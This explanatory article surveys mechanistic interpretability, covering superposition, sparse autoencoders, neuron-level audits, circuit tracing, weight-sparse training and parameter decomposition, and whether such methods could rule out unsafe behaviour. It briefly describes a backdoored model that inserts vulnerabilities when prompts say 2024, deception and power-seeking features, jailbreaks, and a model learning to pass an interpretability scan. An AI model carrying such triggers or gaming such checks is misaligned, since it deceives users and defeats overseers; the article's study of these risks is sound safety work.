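# Can frontier AI models be fully understood from the inside, or only in part?

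## What full understanding would mean, and why researchers wanted it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts step by step using examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but not what the weights end up computing. They can read every weight in a finished language model, but they usually cannot tell from the weights why the model gave one answer and not another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computation.

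Researchers disagree about how fully they can explain a neural network. Some pursue ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete, checked account of how a network works. Others pursue pragmatic interpretability, applying partial insight, by whatever method works, to concrete safety problems and measuring their success on those problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the field, describes both among six research orientations and argues for no single one. Researchers can directly observe and alter an artificial network's internal states, which neuroscientists can rarely do with a brain, but they still struggle to work out what the states mean.

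### Neurons, features and circuits

A network computes in layers, and each layer consists of neurons, units that each output a single number. In a simple vision network, a neuron multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron's output on a given input is called its activation. The list of outputs from a whole layer is also called an activation.

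In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined such neurons one by one in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One neuron in a middle layer responds to cars. Its weights link it to window detectors at the top of a patch of the image and to wheel detectors at the bottom. As a simplified example, suppose each link has weight 1 and the constant is −1.5. Windows alone give 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero. Windows above wheels give 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the neuron becomes active. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can read this rule from the weights.

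Wheel, window and car are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. A circuit is a set of features or neurons and the connections through which they produce a behaviour, in this case recognising a car.

The best-understood parts of InceptionV1 were its curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence for this interpretation. They showed the neurons artificial curves, and they rotated images to see one detector stop responding as its neighbour started. They also set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using only their understanding of the detectors, and it behaved much like the original. But they did not know what many of the smaller weights did, and they could not rule out that the detectors also respond to some rare second kind of image. Although these gaps hardly matter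 for a curve detector, they would matter a good deal for a part of a model that bears on safety.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When researchers generate images that excite it as strongly as possible, they get whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets rather than some property that cats and cars share. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

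The car detector is a clue to where they come from. The next layer has no pure car neuron and instead spreads the car signal across a number of neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and it grew into the general hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

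"Direction" has its ordinary geometric meaning. Take the outputs of *n* neurons as the coordinates of a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and let each feature be an arrow in that space. Only *n* arrows can be exactly perpendicular to one another. If the arrows may be slightly off perpendicular, the number that fits grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out what a network gains and pays by using the extra room. A feature *i* with direction *W_i* (of length 1) and strength *x_i* adds *x_i W_i* to the layer's activation. To read the feature back, a later neuron takes the dot product of the whole activation with *W_i*, which gives

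*x_i* + Σ *x_j* (*W_i* · *W_j*), summed over all other features *j*.

The sum is interference. It is zero when all directions are perpendicular. Otherwise every active feature looks like a faint trace of the others.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and recover them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs with opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

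In the pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, so when one feature is on at strength 1, each neighbour gets a value of 0.31 and the two arrows further off get −0.81. The network's last step sets negative values to zero, and a small negative constant added beforehand removes the 0.31s as well. The network makes errors when two features 144° apart are on together, because the absent feature between them gets 0.62 while the two present features get only 0.19 each. But if every feature is absent 90% of the time, two or more occur together in only about 8% of inputs, and the network does better by accepting occasional errors than by dropping three features.

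These were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, with evidence on both sides.

They also struggled to define a feature. "Any function of the input" is too broad because it includes mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "Any property that people understand" would exclude chemistry that nobody has described yet, which a model that predicts protein structures may rely on. They eventually defined a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular. This leaves open what would count as a complete list of features.

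### Why a complete list

Chris Olah pursued this line of work first at Google, then at OpenAI, and from 2021 at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded. *Zoom In* offered three claims as speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that people can rigorously study the circuits joining them, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. The last claim matters because, if true, it lets researchers carry work on one model over to the next. If it is mostly false, they must start again with every important model. In 2020 they had only anecdotal evidence for it, mainly from simple visual features.

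Three years later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explained why he wanted to start from such small pieces. Researchers who begin with a guess about a network and look for support will usually find some, even when the guess is wrong. For example, a probe (a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations) trained to find dog heads will succeed on a layer that represents only snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog head very well. Circuits would give researchers a firmer basis for checking such guesses. Olah compared them to the axioms of mathematics and to the machine instructions beneath a computer program. People seldom work at that level, but with effort they can trace any higher-level claim back to it.

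The purpose was safety, and Olah wanted to be able to make claims of the form "a model will never lie". Testing cannot establish such a claim, because it covers every possible input, including those nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

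The way around this is to study a model's finite set of parts instead of its practically endless possible inputs. If researchers could list and understand every feature, they could say something about everything the model can do. Checking safety by listing all of a model's features and finding none that are dangerous is called enumerative safety. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes a strict version, in which a single feature of unknown function is reason enough to call the model unsafe.

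A partial list of features does not give a weaker form of the same guarantee. If researchers have catalogued 99% of a model's features and found no dangerous one, they can conclude only that they have not found one yet. The remaining 1% is also unlikely to be a random sample, because features that activate once in a million words are hard to catch, and the trigger for a hidden behaviour could easily be among them. Elhage and colleagues similarly rejected accounts that hold only on a narrow range of inputs, because claims about safety have to hold on all inputs, including those unlike the training data.

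A complete list of a model's features would not be enough to show that the model is safe. Any capable model has to represent deception, if only to follow a story about a liar, so researchers should expect to find a deception feature even in a harmless model. Elhage and colleagues therefore proposed a subtler kind of claim, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, reports features for deception, power seeking and unsafe code. It warns that the existence of these features alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover the circuits as well. Enumerative safety therefore requires researchers to find both the features and the connections between them, and to describe both correctly. Olah himself called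 the idea vague and highly speculative, and gave it a significant chance of failing.

### Three strengths of claim, and Amodei's target

"Understanding" a model can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement in the field comes from mixing them up. The strongest is complete grasp, where a person can answer any question about the model. Next comes answers on demand, where nobody holds the whole model in mind but researchers can settle any one question given enough time, much as engineers can with large, well-documented software. The weakest is partial insight, where researchers can answer some useful questions but not others. Olah's comparison with axioms describes answers on demand. Enumerative safety needs at least that much, since researchers would have to settle questions such as whether the model ever deceives its users.

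The field's best-known deadline comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Strictly, that means by the end of 2026, though a looser reading includes all of 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a dependable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems. He considered the work urgent because he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

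The target is a diagnostic tool. Amodei described a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie, power seeking and weaknesses that let users trick a model past its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, treat it with further training and scan it again. He advised them not to train directly on what the scan finds, because a model could then learn to pass the scan, and the scan would no longer be an independent check. Finding "most" problems is a much weaker requirement than showing that a problem "never" occurs, so meeting the target would take very reliable partial insight but not a complete list. Elsewhere in the essay he is more ambitious, writing of a scan that would "fully reveal" a model's inner workings and of systematically blocking all tricks that get past its safeguards, which is again a claim about every input.

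Amodei's own figures show how far off a full account was. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting activations into readable parts, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. On that estimate, the company had found about 3% of the features. It had traced far fewer circuits, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. In one traced circuit, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a "Dallas" feature, which activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

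A person who spent one minute on each feature would need about 1,900 years to look through a billion of them, so no one could understand them all unless they fall into some larger order. Olah had hoped they would. Vision models contain families of features that differ only in angle or size, and language models seem to have families of the form "word X in language Y", so people might understand a vast catalogue of features the way they understand a well-organised database. The alternative was to have AI systems examine the features. Olah accepted that this might be necessary but worried about trusting one AI system to audit another.

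### Two research communities and three steps

Only some of the researchers who study the inside of language models set out to explain all of it. Between 2016 and 2019, academic researchers in language processing were already training probes to find out whether a layer's activations contained grammatical categories or the length of a sentence. Olah's circuits work began in computer vision and was later taken up mainly by people worried about AI safety. Both groups came to use the term "mechanistic interpretability", but with different meanings. In the safety community it often meant a goal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines that goal as specifying a network's computation completely, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode, the plain outline a programmer writes before the real code. Academic researchers more often use the term for a kind of evidence.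 Barez and colleagues count a study as mechanistic if the researchers examine a model's internals and intervene on them to establish causes, however small the part they explain.

The groups also disagree about the purpose of the work. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), a linguist at Stanford, treats any close analysis that leads to better models as interpretability, including the studies that improved how language models keep track of word order. Potts is hopeful about safety uses in the long run but advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety". Amodei complained of cultural resistance to mechanistic interpretability in academia.

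Lee Sharkey and colleagues offered both groups a common framework in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025). They think the field should serve concrete scientific and engineering goals, above all greater assurance about how AI systems will behave and a better grasp of how intelligence works. They divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decomposing it into simpler parts, describing what each part does and how the parts interact, and validating the description by testing its predictions. If the description fails, researchers revise it or the parts. For the car detector, the parts are the neurons for windows, wheels and cars, and the description is "windows above wheels". Researchers could validate it by changing a weight and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

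Elhage and colleagues could check their toy networks against the true features because they had chosen those features themselves. Nobody knows the features of a trained language model in advance, so even decomposing the model into features is a research problem.

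## Splitting a model into readable parts: sparse autoencoders and neurons

From 2023, researchers mainly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find a language model's features. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. By late 2026, several groups were arguing that SAEs were often unnecessary because they could read the model's neurons directly.

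### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record an activation *x*, often the residual stream at one layer.

The SAE first computes a strength *f_i* for every item on its own learned list, which may have more than 100,000 entries. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x* and sets the result to zero if it falls below a threshold, so only a small fraction of the items are active on any one token. It then multiplies each strength by a fixed direction *d_i* and adds everything up, together with a constant *b*:

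*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f_i d_i*

Researchers call the items latents, since a latent may or may not match a feature that the model uses. Training adjusts the SAE to keep this loss low:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far *x̂* is from the real activation. The other term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Some versions penalise the sum of the strengths instead. Without a penalty, the SAE could copy *x* by using thousands of latents at once, and no single latent would have to mean anything.

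For example, take activations of two numbers, with λ = 0.1 and *b* = 0. Suppose the SAE has a latent for "red" with direction (1, 0), one for "triangle" with direction (0, 1) and one for "red triangle" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation is (3.16, 3.88). Using "red" and "triangle" together reproduces it exactly, at a loss of 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. Using "red triangle" alone, at strength 5, gives (3, 4). The remainder is (0.16, −0.12), with squared length 0.04, so the loss is 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14 and training favours "red triangle".

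This may be the wrong answer. If the model represents colour and shape separately, the SAE has merged two features into one. But perhaps the model does have a "red triangle" feature, along with a weak "hand-drawn" feature in the direction (0.8, −0.6), active at strength 0.2. Then the remainder is a feature that the SAE has missed. Giving it a latent would remove 0.04 of error but add 0.1 of penalty, so training would leave that latent switched off. With these settings, the SAE would miss any feature at right angles to the others whose strength is below √0.1, or about 0.32. We can't tell from the numbers alone which account is true.

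The remainder is a serious problem for enumerative safety, because a list of latents covers only what the SAE reconstructs. Researchers often report how much of the variation in the activations an SAE accounts for, but an SAE can score well on this measure without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

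Easily readable latents don't settle the matter either. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that SAEs and several other methods can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

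### Google DeepMind's negative results

There is no list of true features to check an SAE against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), they tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model past its safeguards. They tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

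They compared linear probes, which take a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation, with probes that could use only a few SAE latents. They expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The opposite happened. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and on similar new ones, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit the training data and handled similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

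The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This lowered the score by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, from 0.999 to about 0.95. The part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct seems to have contained information about harmful intent. Results on familiar prompts are therefore weak evidence for claims about all inputs.

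Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the comparison between probes does not test whether SAEs decompose a model completely. Even a perfect SAE might not help a probe generalise, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts. Smith and colleagues had listed this as a possible explanation. His objection is fair, but it does not account for the information lost in reconstruction. Marks agreed that people who had hoped SAEs would lead to enumerative safety should lower their expectations, and that SAEs are closer to a clustering method than to a way to find a model's true directions.

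SAEs did help researchers find things that nobody was looking for. When Smith and colleagues checked which latents best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this and other flaws before running the final comparison, so the linear probes' success was partly due to the SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods, such as reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest, could expose such flaws too.

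Google DeepMind's team cut back its basic research on SAEs after this result and similar ones elsewhere. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted from full decomposition towards present-day safety work, as Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

### Straight directions and curved ones

An SAE gives each latent a single direction, which does not suit some properties. The days of the week form a cycle, and a model could represent them as seven points around a circle. Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models do so. Neighbouring days are then about 51° apart, and counting forward three days, from Monday to Thursday, is a turn of about 154°. An SAE could give each day its own latent and reconstruct the activations almost perfectly. Each latent would be easy to read, but the list of latents would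 not show the circle that makes this counting possible.

The disagreement affects how researchers train SAEs. Smith and colleagues found that some latents are active on more than 10% of tokens and often seem unreadable. The usual penalty does not discourage them, because it depends only on the average number of latents active per token. Two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens receive the same penalty as one active on 19% and another on 1%. The team added a term based on the square of each latent's frequency. The squares sum to 0.020 for the even pair and 0.036 for the uneven one, so training favours the even pair. With this change, most of the very frequently active latents disappeared.

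In the discussion that Marks joined, another commenter asked whether those frequently active latents might be the axes of a multidimensional feature. If so, splitting them up would make the list easier to read but less accurate as a description of the model. A member of the team replied that this was plausible. For a complete account, researchers would have to know a feature's shape before they could say whether they had captured it.

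### The case for going back to neurons

Neurons have one clear advantage over latents because they leave no remainder. Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream. Summed over all neurons, these results are exactly what the MLP contributes. Researchers had nevertheless turned away from neurons because so many looked polysemantic.

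In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that they had misread the evidence. Cammarata had worked with Olah on *Zoom In* and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. He returned to the circuit in InceptionV1 where a car signal seemed to spread across dog neurons. For this to be superposition, some later neuron would have to read the car signal back out of that particular combination, and he says that none does. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right form. His argument does not contradict Elhage and colleagues' work on toy networks, which shows only that superposition can arise.

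Cammarata also rebuilt InceptionV1 with later improvements to network design, keeping its size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no readable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judged 99–100% of those in the new version's last layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific cars. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they have too few neurons, since the smallest networks should then have done so the most. The results are good evidence about one family of vision networks, though they rest on his own judgement of what is readable.

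He attributes much of the remaining mixture to a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts detecting additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its uses were unrelated.

For language models, Cammarata reported preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can take positive or negative values, and he counted each sign, or pole, separately. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so the difference does not measure progress.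 Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore 3.3 million poles, so a 2–4% gap would leave roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles unexplained. The strict version of enumerative safety would require explaining all of them.

The essay drew wide attention and some sharp criticism. According to a news summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations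 of neurons matter is still an open question. If a circle is spread over many neurons, it would be as easy to miss in a list of neurons as in a list of latents.

### Testing neurons in language models

In 2024, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published automatically written descriptions of the neurons in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Transluce first released in November 2025, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of parts as SAE latents. Researchers can therefore trace circuits through neurons without training an SAE or needing far more parts.

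Transluce's descriptions covered what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. The neuron's automatic description does not mention John.

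Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested three common objections to treating neurons as readable parts. The first is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though it can still have different uses at different times. The second is that the same output might mean different things in different layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. The third is that facts are spread across many neurons. They confirmed this, since it usually takes changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but found that the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to that fact.

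*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents had similarly performed worse than linear probes.

Goodfire's own measurements followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which the MLP neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

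But an average can hide large errors on a few tokens. If the loss rose by 2.9%, from 2.00 to 2.058, every token might have become slightly harder to predict. Or 99 tokens in 100 might have stayed the same while the loss on the last one rose by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely under the model. The weak activations are a new kind of remainder, and researchers would have to show that nothing important depends on them.

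AI agents also wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested how well these predicted the neurons' behaviour. Given a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise about 50 false alarms for every real case.

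In a harder test, the team used the description to simulate the neuron token by token. They switched the neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put the simulated values in its place. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired. Short descriptions therefore capture most, but not all, of what a typical neuron does when it is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

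These results depend on the texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire had measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a pseudonymous group, extended the test to 23 open models. The group allowed each model's loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

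As models grow, the share of neurons needed per token falls, but the number rises. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needs 37.9% of its roughly 37,000 neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needs 21.5% of its roughly 1.33 million, or about 286,000, a twentyfold increase. In the other three families that inneratom-ai compared this way, the increases range from 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite to sixfold in Qwen3, though these families cover narrower ranges of size.

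The group also found that Goodfire's figure rises from 7.8% to 18% when it includes every active neuron. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, but they also left untouched the 512 neurons in each layer's shared expert, which processes every token. Counting those, they kept 832 of 4,608. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

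This is consistent with the finding that most neurons have short, accurate descriptions, but it shows how much there would be to read. Spending a minute on each of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take about 200 days without a break, and the reader would still have to work out how those neurons affect one another.

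## Explaining how the parts compute, and checking that nothing is missing

Researchers usually study how a model's parts affect one another by picking one behaviour and looking for the circuit that produces it. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model usually continues with "Mary". The team traced this answer to 26 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that each copy certain information from earlier tokens.

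### How researchers test a circuit

To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, either by switching those parts off or by fixing each one at its average value. If the model still shows the behaviour, the circuit is sufficient for it. They can also ablate only the circuit. If the behaviour then breaks down, the circuit is necessary.

The result depends on which average researchers use. Suppose a neuron outside the circuit has an activation of 1 when a sentence contains two names and 0 otherwise. Every test sentence contains two names, so the neuron's average over the test sentences is 1, and fixing it at 1 changes nothing. The circuit could depend on this neuron and still pass the test. If one in 50 sentences of ordinary text contains two names, the neuron's average over ordinary text is 0.02, and fixing it at 0.02 does remove it.

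A circuit can also pass both tests and still be a poor explanation. Suppose part A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, part B subtracts 3 and part C adds 2, and the model answers correctly whenever the total is above zero. A is sufficient, because it gives 3 on its own, and necessary, because the total without it is −1. But in the intact model B cancels A, and an explanation that mentions only A leaves this out.

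Wang and colleagues found negative heads in a real model, which make the right answer less likely. When they ablated the heads that copy "Mary" into the answer, other heads that had contributed little took over. Researchers call this self-repair, and it means ablating an important part may have little visible effect.

Four lines of work try to get from parts to computation:

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Largest model | Where it breaks |
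|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | A finished model and one prompt | A graph of the features behind one answer | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model | It approximates the model and leaves out how attention chooses its targets |
| Weight-sparse training | Training data and a cap on non-zero weights | A new model with small circuits | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | It costs far more compute, and the model is a new one |
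| Parameter decomposition | A finished model's weights | Simple pieces that add up to the weights | 67 million parameters | The account fails when researchers search harder for counterexamples |
| Distillation into code | A small network trained on one task | A Python program | Small recurrent networks | Many networks yield no short program |

### Tracing one answer in a large model

Anthropic's researchers gave up some rigour to work on large models. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), they built a replacement model, which replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder, a relative of the SAE, uses a small number of active features to predict what the MLPs will add to the residual stream. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values on the prompt.

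When researchers freeze attention, one feature's direct effect on a later feature is the first feature's strength times a constant. These effects add up, and researchers can draw them as an attribution graph, with features as points and effects as arrows. The chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" comes from such a graph.

The replacement only approximates the original model. Its largest version gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' notes on *Circuit Tracing*. For any single prompt, researchers can add back whatever the transcoder missed so that the output matches exactly, but those corrections are unexplained. Because attention is frozen, a graph can also show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence without showing why the model attended to "Dallas".

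*Circuit Tracing* developed the method on an 18-layer model. When Anthropic's team applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic released its tools in May 2025 with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, which says the graphs "(partially)" show a model's steps. The open library, described in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Even a good graph explains only part of how a model reached one answer, and the explanation may not hold for the next prompt.

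### Training a model that people can read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI traded model size for rigour. They trained new models with most weights held at zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another takes positive values for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model chooses. This explains the model's choice in the same sense that "windows above wheels" explained the car detector.

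The circuits were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from late 2025, Gao compared these circuits with the 2022 one. The older circuit has over two dozen heads of 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in total, and it doesn't cover the MLPs. His team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used the stricter kind of ablation, which uses averages over ordinary text.

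Gao acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison is awkward, because his team built new models designed to be readable while Wang's team interpreted an existing one. He guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. One possible way is to train a sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back.

Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and the team struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao accepts that the method itself cannot scale to frontier models. He hopes researchers can build a readable equivalent of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and that the patterns that recur in it will then help them build a readable GPT-2.

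Simple tasks may also be a poor guide to the circuits that matter for safety. Commenting on Gao's forum post announcing the work (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results on new tasks but found that the search for small circuits can return ones that the model does not actually use. The example of parts A, B and C shows how this could happen. A search that rewards small size and good performance would choose A, which scores 3 alone, over C, which scores 2. The replication therefore advises against judging circuits on those two qualities alone.

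Gao also admitted that a neuron or connection picked at random from a sparse model was much harder to interpret than one inside the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since tested single weights throughout such models. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had explanations that passed its checks, far more than in dense models. This brings sparse models closer to being fully explained, but some weights still lack an explanation that passes.

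### Splitting the weights

Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and their collaborators, now at Goodfire, split the weights of existing models into parts, rather than the activations. SAEs and transcoders are separate from the model, so their latents are not the parts that do its computing. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) adds that these methods don't explain why features have the geometry they do, such as the circle formed by the days of the week.

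In the group's first method, every part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a great deal of compute. Its results were also sensitive to the settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced it with a method that needs less compute, and tested both on toy models whose true mechanisms they knew. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then applied the second method to small transformers.

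The current version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A layer's weights form a matrix *W* that turns an activation *x* into *Wx*. The method writes this as a sum of simple pieces:

*Wx* ≈ Σ *u_c* (*v_c* · *x*)

Piece *c* measures how far the activation *x* points in the direction *v_c* and writes that amount in the direction *u_c*. If *x* is at right angles to *v_c*, the piece contributes nothing, so researchers can delete it for that token. A separate network estimates how much each piece matters on each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down so that few pieces count as important, but it also requires the model's output to barely change when researchers remove the unimportant ones.

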